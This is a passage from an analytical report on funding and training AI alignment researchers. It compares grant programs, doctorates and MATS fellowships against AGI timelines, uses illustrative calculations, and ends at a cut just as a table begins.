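At those sizes, $10 million would pay for five of the largest grants or a hundred of the smallest. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a full list of recipients or an account of their results, so it's hard to say how many were already senior or how many stayed in alignment after the money ran out. The number who stayed matters most, because the program was partly meant to bring new people in. A year's fellowship also covers only about a fifth of a typical doctorate. It could get a student to change topic, but someone else had to pay for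 the rest of the training.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has been much more open about its program. It launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropic funders. Later partners raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each.

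The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* allowed six weeks for first applications and a week to shortlist them. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to work on a full proposal with a sponsor from the program. AISI aimed to give its decisions between 5 and 19 November, at most 16 weeks after the call. The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, nearly seven months after the call, in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Some recipients may have heard earlier, since ministers timed the announcement for an international summit on AI. AISI also normally pays monthly in arrears, which is easier for a university than for a small group without savings.

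Some of the recipients are very senior, though mostly in other subjects. One of AISI's three example projects belongs to Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who both hold named chairs in economics. Another belongs to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who study how to make AI training more predictable. The third belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. AISI presumably picked impressive examples, so the typical recipient may be less senior.

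Another award gave three principal investigators at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, two years of funding for five people to work full time on whether models can detect when they are being tested. The investigators were already at the institute and had a research question ready. The grant gave them staff, which a funder can provide fairly quickly, and those staff will get two years of experience under people who know the subject.

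Most of these projects are still running, so it's too early to judge the results. In February the government said a second round would open in the summer. But a later notice on the program's home page, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, says a similar program is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A professor who had begun to move a research group towards alignment in the hope of a summer grant would have had to find the money elsewhere. The sums are tiny compared with the NIH's, but this kind of interruption makes it risky for people with secure careers to change direction.

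### What funders committed in 2025 and 2026

The largest published increase comes from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder previously called Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building. The funder expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

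Other published sums are much smaller. They include the Alignment Project's £27 million and the more than $5 million shared by 11 recipients in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, received over $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Coefficient Giving was one of its principal supporters, so adding the totals would count some money twice. None of these totals includes AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

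Coefficient Giving's commitments will have grown about sixfold in two years, while the NIH's budget took five years to double. This somewhat overstates the difference, because a commitment made in 2026 may cover several years of work. For example, Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three. Even so, the increase is steep enough that the NIH's experience is a fair warning.

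Coefficient Giving also makes decisions much faster than it used to. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. But it reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and says a shortage of its own staff is the main limit on its impact. It is recruiting, so it has a reason to say this, but its largest alignment grant supports the claim.

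### What money can and can't buy quickly

That grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 to combine theoretical research on alignment with large-scale automation. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Resolution will receive $108 million in any case. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing it needs, so the funder has allowed for Resolution not finding enough suitable people.

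Computing power is the easiest thing to buy. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), for instance, offers projects up to $50,000 in credits on the company's service for training models. A researcher with an experiment ready can use the credits at once. Resolution wants computing power for its experiments and for AI systems that help with mathematics and programming. A group with that plan could spend far more than $50,000 without hiring anyone.

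Engineers take longer to find, but the market for them is large, and a good one can be useful within weeks if a senior researcher has already decided what to build. Hiring them is perhaps the most valuable quick use of new money. A researcher with good ideas and no staff may spend most of the week fixing code, and two engineers could free up that time for the next question. The tenth engineer probably adds much less, because somebody still has to choose and check the work of all ten. NIH-funded laboratories added junior staff in much the same way, and it's hard to see the effect in their publications.

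Money can also free existing experts from other duties. A grant can pay a university to excuse a professor from teaching, or give a nonprofit's director two years without fundraising. If the person already works on alignment, they can start the extra work almost immediately. The loss to alignment depends on which duties they drop. It is small if a professor teaches one fewer undergraduate course, but larger if the professor stops supervising doctoral students who would have joined the field.

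None of this increases the number of senior alignment researchers this year. Resolution lists the shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams among the obstacles to spending money in the field. It admits that it may make the shortage worse by recruiting the same people, and with $160 million it can pay well above nonprofit and academic rates. Its founders include AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and other members of the team that ran the Alignment Project. AISI didn't link their move to its change of plan for 2026, and the two may be unrelated. But a grant program like the Alignment Project needs people who can judge 800 proposals and advise the winners, and some of the people who did that work are now at Resolution.

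Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and has no current plans to hire anyone who would need substantial mentoring. It recognises that this could reduce opportunities for people early in their careers, and says it would welcome ideas for avoiding that. The choice makes sense for an organisation that thinks superintelligence might be only a few years away. But if other well-funded groups do the same, the field will have more senior people in well-paid research jobs and fewer with time to teach, and several years later it will have a shortage of people to succeed them.

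### What each case would have delivered after 3 and 15 years

If transformative AI had come in 2001, three years after the NIH doubling began, the visible gain from the extra funding would have been modest. The NIH made 5% more first-time awards and 12% more awards to established scientists that year than in 1998. Grants were larger, and laboratories had more postdocs. Almost nobody who entered science because of the new money would have been leading a laboratory yet.

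Fifteen years would have been enough for some of them. Someone who finished a doctorate at 30 in 1998 and won a first R01 at 43, about the average age, would have had a laboratory for two years by 2013. But the success rate for newcomers fell below 15% in the years between, and many who started at the same time had probably left research by then.

Freeman and Van Reenen argue that funders should prefer a young scientist to an equally good older one because the younger one has more working years left, which is also why Ord thought a degree worth more at 22 than at 50. This is a good reason to fund a 30-year-old over a 60-year-old if transformative AI is 15 years away, but it hardly matters if it is three years away, since both could work until then.

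The alignment programs would have produced more within three years than the NIH doubling did, because they mostly paid for specific projects by people who were ready to start. A student with a Superalignment fellowship from early 2024 would have finished the fellowship well before 2027, though perhaps not the doctorate. The ELLIS Institute's two-year project should also end within three years, leaving AI developers about a year to use the findings.

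After 15 years, the findings would probably matter less than whether the researchers stayed in alignment. The ELLIS grant pays five people for two years each, or ten years of work in total. If one of them stayed afterwards, that person would add one year of work by year 3 and 13 years by year 15, more than the grant paid for. AISI's grant wouldn't cover those 13 years, so someone would have to pay that person's salary.

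## The doctorate as training for research leads

A doctorate (PhD) is the most established way to learn to run research. Over several years, a student works on a few open-ended projects under a supervisor and has to discover something new. Many ideas fail and reviewers reject many papers, so students also learn when to drop a project and how to start again.

People who received US doctorates in computer and information science in 2024 took a median of 5.6 years to finish after starting the program, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*, from NCSES, the US government's statistical agency for science and engineering. Their median age was 30.8, and they had earned their first degree a median of 8.2 years earlier. The 5.6 years can include master's study, because NCSES counts from the start of the master's degree if the student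 took it at the same university in the same field (*Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*).

British doctorates are usually shorter. Grad Coach, a student coaching company, gives the example of a UK funder that pays for three and a half years of full-time study, though students can take longer to finish. Doctorates take three to seven years depending on the country, according to *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who quit a PhD in Germany. In much of continental Europe students need a master's degree first, so those with shorter doctorates don't always finish at a younger age.

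### Gleave's argument for taking one

In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argue that newcomers undervalue the degree as preparation for becoming a *research lead*, someone who generates research ideas, filters them and decides how to respond to the results. The role is close to that of a senior researcher, with more emphasis on inventing a new agenda. The opinions are mainly those of Adam Gleave, who took his doctorate at Berkeley and later founded FAR.AI. His co-authors drafted the essay from conversations with him.

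Gleave's main reason is that a mentor can give frequent feedback. A student who proposes an idea every week hears the mentor's judgement of it and the reasoning behind that judgement. He advises students to learn to predict the judgements of as many good researchers as they can. Eventually they will start to disagree with their supervisor, which he takes as a sign that they are becoming research leads.

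Gleave suggests that doctoral students spend the first year or two on other people's ideas, which need not concern safety, to learn how to run and write up experiments. Meanwhile, the student keeps a list of ideas and turns the best into proposals of a page or two. Safety researchers can comment on whether the work would matter, and other AI researchers on whether it is feasible. After that, the student works mostly on their own ideas and tries to connect them into an agenda. Gleave thinks the three to five years of funding are enough to try at least two ambitious agendas.

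He admits that a doctorate does little to teach students to judge whether a result would make AI safer, so they have to learn that elsewhere, for example by interning with a safety team. He also doesn't think most people in AI safety should do one. Someone who mainly wants to build and run experiments will learn faster as an engineer on a good team, and a doctorate is of limited use in operations, communications or project management.

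For future leads, though, he thinks the alternatives are usually much worse. Independent researchers tend to work alone, and he thinks most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week. Engineers and other contributors at AI companies mostly carry out their managers' agendas. Nonprofits often have set agendas too, and many of their staff are too junior to be good mentors. He still recommends such jobs for a year or two before a doctorate, partly because companies teach engineering better than universities.

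The evidence for this ranking is thin. Gleave notes that most research leads at AI companies seem to have doctorates, and *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that the vast majority of research leads in the field have them. But strong programs choose people who are already good at research. The same guide estimates that an applicant to a top-20 machine-learning program probably needs a workshop paper as first author and a major conference paper as third author. Today's leads also chose their training when there were fewer other routes into the field.

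Two readers of Gleave and colleagues disagreed about where future researchers will train, though neither offered figures. One thought only universities could produce good researchers in large numbers over the next few years, but worried that supervisors were leaving for industry. The other was willing to bet that AI companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities, and thought five years as a research engineer taught research at least as well as most doctorates. This reader also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without a doctorate.

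### The case against

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* objects to the length of the commitment, especially for people who expect transformative AI soon, and to how much depends on the supervisor, who may have many students, know little about a student's topic and meet them once a week. Some students have little freedom to choose problems because a professor hired them for a particular project. The writer worked on technical AI safety and is less confident that the advice applies outside Germany.

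The writer also thinks academics are too far from the companies that would use their findings. Academics often guess which problems matter and then spend years on them. They can't examine the most advanced unpublished models, and they have much less computing power than the companies do. In the comments, the writer called the lack of computing power a medium-sized problem, because academics can test many ideas on small models. The writer had still dropped ideas because of it.

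The essay also gives two counterexamples to the belief that researchers need the degree, since the leads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. They show that a doctorate isn't necessary, at least in a field where experiments give quick results. Gleave thinks those quick results make the lack of a mentor less of a handicap in interpretability. But two unusually successful cases don't show which route gives a typical graduate better odds.

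The two essays agree more on the central question than their titles suggest. One writer lists research taste among the good reasons for a doctorate, because students can try their own ideas and watch them fail. The same writer doubts that anyone would learn it by following a boss's instructions. The other, Gleave, thinks an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a doctorate at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety. Both tell applicants to question a supervisor's current students before accepting a place.

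A commenter with a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience was harsher, estimating that students usually spend less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programs. That figure probably isn't typical of machine learning, since Gleave had almost complete control over his time, but his experience may be just as unusual. If the figure were typical, most of his case would fail.

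The essay argues that taking a university place can add a person to the field, because the place might otherwise go to someone with no interest in AI safety. A job at an AI safety organisation would usually go to another applicant who also cares about safety. This difference should interest funders, and the university or a general science funder often pays for the place, which leaves alignment money for other things.

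### Whether the choice depends on timelines

Alex Lawsen, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, argued in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023) that the date of transformative AI should have little influence on the decision to do a doctorate. He used a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus. Its median date for AGI was July 2027, but it gave a 41% chance of a date after January 2029, six years away at the time. Excluding a 9% chance that AGI already existed by the question's definition raised the 41% to 45% (41/91). If work after AGI were worthless, a six-year delay would therefore preserve 45% of a career's value, and a doctorate that made someone a little more than twice as effective would be worth it.

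That figure is probably too low, because it doesn't account for how long the person could work after finishing. If you count useful years over a 30-year career and interpolate between the published percentages, a little under 60% of those years remain after the delay.

Lawsen also compares a doctorate to an entry-level research job rather than six unproductive years. He points out that Collin Burns had published notable research by the second year of his doctorate. People who skip the degree also spend their first years learning. He thinks how well a doctorate suits someone matters more than the delay.

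He lists several exceptions. More uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive can also mean a higher chance that it arrives very soon. If it does, it will probably come from scaling up current methods, and universities have poor access to the largest models. Some students can't find a supervisor who will let them work on alignment. Many jobs don't require a doctorate, so it makes sense to apply for those first.

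In the replies, one reader pointed out that Lawsen had shown only that people shouldn't plan around a single date, a weaker claim than the one in his title. The reader argued that if forecasts move earlier, fewer people should take doctorates, even if a doctorate is still right for those it suits best. Lawsen answered that he didn't think anyone should allocate talent by first deciding how many people should take each path.

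In a more damaging reply, the author expected the AI safety community to be growing by at least 10–20% a year when the danger arrived, so community-building work would lose about that much value with each year of delay. If the same discount applied to a whole career, six years of growth would reduce the 45% to between 15% and 25%, and the doctorate would have to make someone four to seven times as effective.

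Lawsen agreed that growth matters but thought other considerations favoured waiting. People working just before AGI will know much more about what it looks like. Research leads may become more valuable as the field grows, if most newcomers are juniors who need direction. Leaving a doctorate is also easier than entering one, so a student who learns that AI is close can quit and take a job, though he conceded that this doesn't help if AGI has already arrived. And a doctorate removes a person's most junior years of ordinary work, whereas in the growth calculation it delays every year of work by six years.

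This last point seems the strongest. Someone who would have been a mediocre engineer in 2027 loses little by being a student that year, provided they learn at least as fast. The argument about juniors has become less certain since 2023, because employers now seem to want fewer of them.

Lawsen's title is therefore about right for someone choosing between medians of 15 and 25 years, but wrong for someone whose median has fallen from 15 years to 3, because the advantage needed to justify a six-year wait rises from about 1.3 times to 3.6. His critic similarly thought that moving from 25 years to 20 would hardly matter, but that the probability of AGI within ten years could matter a great deal.

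### Kidd's exercise

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, proposed a way to make the choice explicit in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* (2023). You write down how likely you think AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042. For each year, you make the plan you would follow if you were certain of that date, and estimate how much that plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe. You then multiply each estimate by the probability of its year and work towards the plan with the highest result. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the largest value.)

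Suppose a computer science graduate in 2023 assigned the three dates probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. All the numbers below are invented, and the units of impact are arbitrary.

| Plan | Impact if 2027 | Impact if 2032 | Impact if 2042 | Kidd's score | Score across all dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For 2027: join a safety team as an engineer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| For 2032: doctorate on alignment, then lead projects | 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 2.0 | 4.25 |
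| For 2042: doctorate in the best department on any topic, then build a research group | 0 | 1 | 8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Kidd's score for the alignment doctorate is 5 × 0.4, or 2.0, so his rule selects the plan for 2042. But the rule counts a plan's value only in the year the plan was made for. If the graduate includes the other two dates, the alignment doctorate is clearly best and the plan for 2042 comes last. Kidd does suggest blending the plans, mainly for people who want some impact whatever the date. But a plan's value in other years is part of its expected value, so the last column is a better guide even for someone who doesn't mind the risk.

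One reader asked why Kidd had chosen those years. The reader thought transformative AI would probably arrive within five years, so 2024, 2026 and 2028 would have been more useful to them. Kidd replied that his dates mattered in his own forecast and were a reasonable default given opinion in the field, but that anyone could use other dates.

The choice of dates affects the result. A doctorate begun in autumn 2027 would end in 2033 at the US median, just after Kidd's middle date of 2032. If the graduate repeated the exercise today, nothing they did would have much effect by 2027, and the alignment doctorate's impact in 2032 might fall from 5 to 1.5. With the other numbers unchanged, its lead over the engineering job would shrink from 1.25 to 0.3. Someone starting now would do better to use dates such as 2029, 2033 and 2042, which at least separate a half-finished doctorate from a finished one.

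Kidd told people to consider what would happen if everyone used his method. A commenter feared that they would all do doctorates and the field would produce less research in the meantime. The commenter thought that having fewer low-quality papers would partly make up for this, and that doctoral research might attract more academics. Graduates with similar skills will fill in similar tables and choose the same plan. If a hundred of them pick the doctorate, safety teams will be short of engineers, and the next engineer will be worth more than the table assumed. Someone doing the exercise should therefore estimate the value of one more person on each path, given what others are likely to choose.

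Another objection was that a plan also affects what you learn. Someone who assumes a date is certain sees no value in testing that assumption, or in finding out whether they are good at research. An internship or a short research project before a doctorate would provide some evidence of their ability. One commenter recommended this to people who expected to be great researchers in ten years but had never tried research.

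### What 80,000 Hours advised in 2026

In a May 2026 interview about his new book of career advice, Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, described several scenarios for AI progress (Qureshi, 2026). In one, companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows around 2028 to 2030. In another, shortages of computing power and other obstacles delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop improving and progress stalls, potentially for decades.

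He doesn't advise everyone to bet on the earliest dates. A new university student may not graduate before 2029, so young people have a reason to aim at the middle scenario. Established people have a reason to concentrate on the early one, because someone with ten years' experience in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a fresh graduate. That estimate is about influence in government, not research.

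Todd suggests that a person's best target date is where their rising ability to help crosses the falling *leverage* of AI work. This isn't quite right mathematically, because the crossing point depends on the units. Waiting is worthwhile as long as ability grows by a larger percentage each year than leverage falls, after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first. That could justify a long wait for a student whose usefulness doubles in a year, but hardly any for an experienced researcher who improves by 5% a year.

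The new advice also emphasizes speed more. Todd says people have changed careers within months by learning the basics, talking to people in the field, applying widely for jobs and fellowships, and producing a piece of work to show employers. Those who get no offers can spend a year or two building a useful skill elsewhere and then reassess.

The organisation's guide to technical research had changed less. In August 2026 it still said that the decision to do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines, and that transformative AI was plausible by the end of the 2030s. It also said the line between contributors and leads was increasingly blurry at some large AI companies. If so, a company job has become a more realistic way to learn to set an agenda, which weakens the case for a doctorate whenever transformative AI arrives.

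### What a doctorate delivers after 3 and 15 years

Suppose two equally able graduates start today. One joins a safety team and produces half a unit of useful research in the first year and one unit a year after that. The other does a six-year doctorate on an alignment topic and produces 0.2 units a year for the first two years and 0.8 a year for the next four. The numbers are again invented, but the doctoral student's roughly follow Gleave's description of a student who learns on other people's projects before working independently.

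If transformative AI came after 3 years, the doctoral student would have produced 1.2 units and the employee 2.5. The student would have had about a year of independent work and would probably have supervised an intern at most. A student whose doctorate was on an unrelated topic would have contributed nothing to alignment.

After 15 years, the employee would have produced 14.5 units. The graduate who took the doctorate would have produced 3.6 as a student and then worked for nine years, so their total would be higher if they averaged more than 1.2 units a year as a lead. If the doctorate had been on an unrelated topic, the threshold would be 1.6. Both rates seem achievable for someone who does become a lead, and the totals leave out the people a lead could train. For example, a graduate who became a professor straight after the doctorate could have seen a first doctoral student finish by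 about year 12.

But the employee may also become a lead. If that happened after eight years, the doctorate would have given the graduate only two extra years as a lead, and both people would produce the same amount per year from then on. To make up for the graduate's slower start, a year of a lead's work would have to be worth nearly twice a year of a contributor's.

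## Short fellowships and the shortage of mentors

A fellowship offers some of a doctorate's mentoring in months rather than years, so it suits people who expect transformative AI soon. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000–2,500 people will finish research fellowships in AI safety in 2026. Many of them are junior and will need senior researchers to supervise their next few years of work.

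### How MATS works

MATS, which Kidd describes as the largest AI safety research fellowship, selects fellows in three stages. For the program that starts in January 2027, MATS first asked applicants about their background, set them written questions and gave them a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who want to do experimental research then take tests of research taste and technical skill, which can include three to five hours of coding. Applicants who pass apply to *streams*, groups in which one or more mentors pursue a shared agenda. Mentors often interview applicants or set them a further test before ranking them, and MATS then makes matches using both the mentors' and the applicants' rankings.

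Applications closed on 6 September, so a fellow who starts on 19 January will have waited more than four months. This wait counts towards the lead time and is longer than the main part of the fellowship, which usually lasts 10 or 12 weeks.

MATS tells applicants that most fellows spend the early weeks working out a project with their mentor and then revise it as they go. Fellows also meet regularly with a *research manager*, a MATS staff member who supports the project. They write a research plan during the fellowship and present a poster to other researchers at the end.

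About 75% of MATS fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months, according to a MATS call reposted on DMANET (2025), a mailing list on discrete mathematics and algorithms. Most fellows therefore spend 9 to 15 months in the program.

The program has grown quickly, as figures from MATS's review of winter 2023–24, MATS's *Summer 2025* and MATS's *Summer 2026* show.

| Program | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
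|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The number of mentors has grown faster than the number of fellows, perhaps because more mentors share a project. The Anthropic researchers who mentor for MATS, for example, use a joint application and tend to supervise projects together, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. MATS moved to three programs a year in 2026.

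Before the 2026 programs began, Kidd gave the cost of each additional fellow as $40,800. It is probably higher now, since Winter 2027 fellows get a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing, or $43,200 before housing, meals and travel, though some may not use their whole computing budget. None of these figures includes the mentors' time, because MATS doesn't pay its mentors. Senior researchers who supervise fellows give up some of their own research, and this may well be a greater loss to the field than the money.

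### What fellows do afterwards

Kidd reports that 80% of people who took part in MATS before 2025 work on AI safety. MATS now gives 75% for those who took part before 2026. Results haven't necessarily got worse, since the newer figure includes people who have had less time to find a job.

The most detailed evidence comes from an older survey of alumni of the first four MATS programs, the last of which ran in summer 2023. MATS ran the survey in 2024, and 72 people replied, or 46% of the alumni. Of those who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The share of all alumni still working on alignment could have been anywhere from 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, to 90%, if they had all stayed.

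In the survey, 78% of respondents also said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS brought publication forward by more than six months for 10% of respondents, and by one to six months for 14%. The most common publication was a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, so some of these were probably fairly small pieces of work.

Among MATS fellows who responded to a survey, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentoring. This is encouraging for training people with few mentors, because beginners can help each other without taking up senior researchers' time. However, the peers may have been so helpful because mentors picked them. The mentors who helped least generally had very little time or were new to mentoring.

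A few people thought MATS had held them back in some way. One had left a job as a machine-learning engineer and thought staying would have done more for their engineering skills.

### Whether they would have joined anyway

In 2024, yams (a username), Jones and colleagues explained MATS's approach to selection. Learning to contribute meaningfully usually takes years, but the research phase lasted only 10 weeks, so MATS found it more reliable to choose people who were "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a very fast learner from scratch.

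Alumni chosen in this way would probably do well even if the program taught them very little. Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist, makes this objection in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit of 17 programs that include MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None of the 17 had published a comparison of participants with similar people who didn't take part. Thomas-Walters was especially struck that 30% of respondents to the MATS survey would have come without a stipend. People that motivated are the most likely to have found another way into alignment.

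A fellowship may not enlarge the field even if it brings in someone who would otherwise have stayed out. If the fellow's employer had another applicant who was just as good, the fellowship only changed who got the job.

Counting only the fellows who would not otherwise have entered the field could greatly raise the cost per person. MATS spends $40,800 per fellow, and 80% go on to work in the field, so it spends $51,000 for each person who does. If three-quarters of them would have entered the field anyway, it spends $204,000 for each additional person. The three-quarters figure is invented, because none of the 17 programs has published a measured one.

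Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. If the two groups were about equally promising, a difference in how many work on AI safety 18 months later would mostly be due to the program. This requires scores near the cut-off to be close to random, and there is some evidence that they are. An unsigned and apparently machine-written analysis of selection data from MATS (2026) lists about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026. According to the analysis, application data from three earlier programs explained only 8–34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, and a coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors rated them. These figures understate how well selection works, because mentors rate only the people they accepted, who are already quite similar.

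A reader who works with ML4Good, another training program, objected that a cohort's three best participants often have more impact than the other twelve combined. A comparison at the cut-off would miss them. When a different reader raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters argued that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. The comparison would therefore help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but it couldn't show whether the program should exist.

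Some individual cases are more convincing than the averages. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the programme. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, which alumni also founded, thought his research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later.

Kidd, replying to the audit, said that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, rather than to be the only reason they get there. This aim is reasonable if timelines are short, since a person who starts a year earlier does an extra year of work before transformative AI arrives. But that extra year is a smaller benefit than the whole career gained when someone would not otherwise have entered the field.

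The audit found no comparison group for the Anthropic Fellows Program either, so it can't show whether that program or MATS helps its participants more. Several people whom the researcher Alex Turner mentored at MATS went on to the Anthropic program, according to his website, TurnTrout. If both programs counted these people as successes, they would be counted twice.

### From a first job to a senior role

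Many more fellows are ready for a job than for a senior role. At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked mentors what 56 of the fellows could achieve. Mentors thought 77% could write a paper as first author for a top conference and 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, but only 16% could found a research organisation. Research taste is probably the ability that takes longest to develop, and fellows rated their improvement in it at an average of only 1.35 points out of 10.

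MATS doesn't seem to have published how many of its alumni now mentor others or lead teams. The closest figure is that 10% of pre-2025 alumni founded organisations or teams, which leaves out those who became senior in ones founded by other people. Kidd said that new organisations, leading roles and field-defining research typically come 6 to 18 months after the program. But he was describing MATS's most impactful results, so the typical fellow probably takes longer.

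Some alumni have become senior quickly. Alex Cloud went from fellow to co-mentor in a single round, according to Turner, who mentored him. Lisa Thiergart, a fellow in winter 2022–23, became a research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later a senior director at another organisation. Joseph Bloom, who was in MATS's winter 2023–24 program less than three years ago, now leads the Model Transparency team at AISI, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

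MATS or their mentors chose to highlight these people from more than 446 fellows in the program's first four years (the total that MATS gave before its summer 2026 program). Their careers show that a fellow can become a senior researcher in less than three years, but give little evidence of how often this happens. These people may also have had years of relevant experience when they started the program.

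### What employers say they lack

MATS has twice interviewed people in the field about the kinds of researcher they need. In winter and spring 2024, yams and colleagues held 31 interviews, lasting from half an hour to two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others, and sorted researchers into three types. *Connectors* link theory to experiments and come up with new agendas. *Iterators* run experiments quickly and learn from the results, often within an existing agenda. *Amplifiers* know enough to do research but are best at managing people and projects. A senior researcher needs some strengths of each type.

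Most employers wanted Iterators, but groups of 10 to 30 people wanted Amplifiers even more. Few were looking for Connectors, although most would make an exception for someone with an excellent record. In a reply to a reader, one of the researchers said many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

Iterators were also fairly quick to train. Connectors needed a lot of time with experienced people and produced little while they trained, so a program that wants quick results has a reason to avoid them.

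The study began as a check on the common claim that AI safety mainly lacks research leaders. The researchers found the claim somewhat true, mostly for mid-sized organisations that needed more people to lead. Even there, soft skills often mattered more than original insight. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team responded that management was the most important role the team was hiring for, and that a lack of managers would probably limit its growth.

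One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need was a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This seems right, because a person with a new agenda often founds an organisation, so nobody will have advertised a job for them.

By late 2025 the shortage of supervisors had become the main theme. In the last quarter of that year, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. He reports that many talented juniors are entering the field, but that even organisations with money to hire have too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many people before quality suffers. Employers therefore want people who need very little supervision. To find them, they trust most their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement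 they know.

Fellowships also help employers assess candidates, because a mentor who has watched someone work for months can tell an employer much more than the employer would learn from an interview. But Teichman reports that three months is often too short to distinguish researchers who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. The 6-to-12-month extension should help. Some employers wanted four-week trials instead, which would let them test four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

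Both studies report impressions, as Teichman makes clear about his own, and they give few figures for how common each view was. MATS also chose whom to interview and has an interest in what people conclude about training. Still, a fellowship has little to gain from reporting that employers can't absorb juniors, so that finding is somewhat more believable.

### Why willing mentors don't end the shortage

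MATS has had more people offering to mentor than it could use. For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have 80 places. For summer 2025, 115 people applied and 57 became mentors. This appears to contradict Teichman's interviews.

Part of the explanation is mentor quality. Kidd thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows, and the alumni survey shows that mentors differ a good deal in how much they help. The other part is probably how long the help lasts. If a fellow needs two hours a week of a senior researcher's time, a 12-week fellowship takes 24 hours. If the fellow then takes a job and needs the same weekly help for two working years of 48 weeks, the employer has to find 192 hours, eight times as many. Plenty of senior researchers can spare 24 hours for someone they chose, but far fewer can take on a beginner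 for two years, and then another one the year after.

Research managers can reduce mentors' load. MATS reports that the median mentor in winter 2023–24 estimated getting 10% more done because of them. Research managers are also hard to find, but 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* suggests that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job well. Training more research managers may increase supervision faster than waiting for fellows to become senior.

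Kidd has also sought funding for a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers. If even a few of them took on trainees as a result, the residency would ease the shortage of mentors more than training another class of beginners would.

### When mentoring repays the time it takes

A hypothetical example shows how long a field might take to recover the research time its mentors give up. Suppose 100 senior researchers each spend 20% of their time mentoring. The field then loses 20 *senior-years* each year, where one senior-year is a year of full-time research by one senior researcher. From year 4, the mentoring produces 20 new senior researchers a year, who all do research full time.

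After *t* years, the mentors have given up 20*t* senior-years. The field has 20(*t* − 4) new senior researchers by then, and adding up their work since year 4 gives 10(*t* − 4)². The time is repaid when

10(*t* − 4)² = 20*t*

The field breaks even in year 8, when the new researchers have contributed 160 senior-years, as many as the mentors have given up. It is furthest behind in year 5, with a net loss of 90 senior-years, and from then on it gains more each year than it gives up.

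Trainees also do useful work before they become senior. MATS notes that fellows help mentors with research and give them practice at supervising. If these benefits offset half the time a mentor spends, training a fellow breaks even in about year 6.6. Half seems plausible for a fellow who finishes a good paper on the mentor's agenda, but too generous for one who needs a lot of help.

The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

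| Change to the example | Year in which mentoring is repaid |
|---|---|
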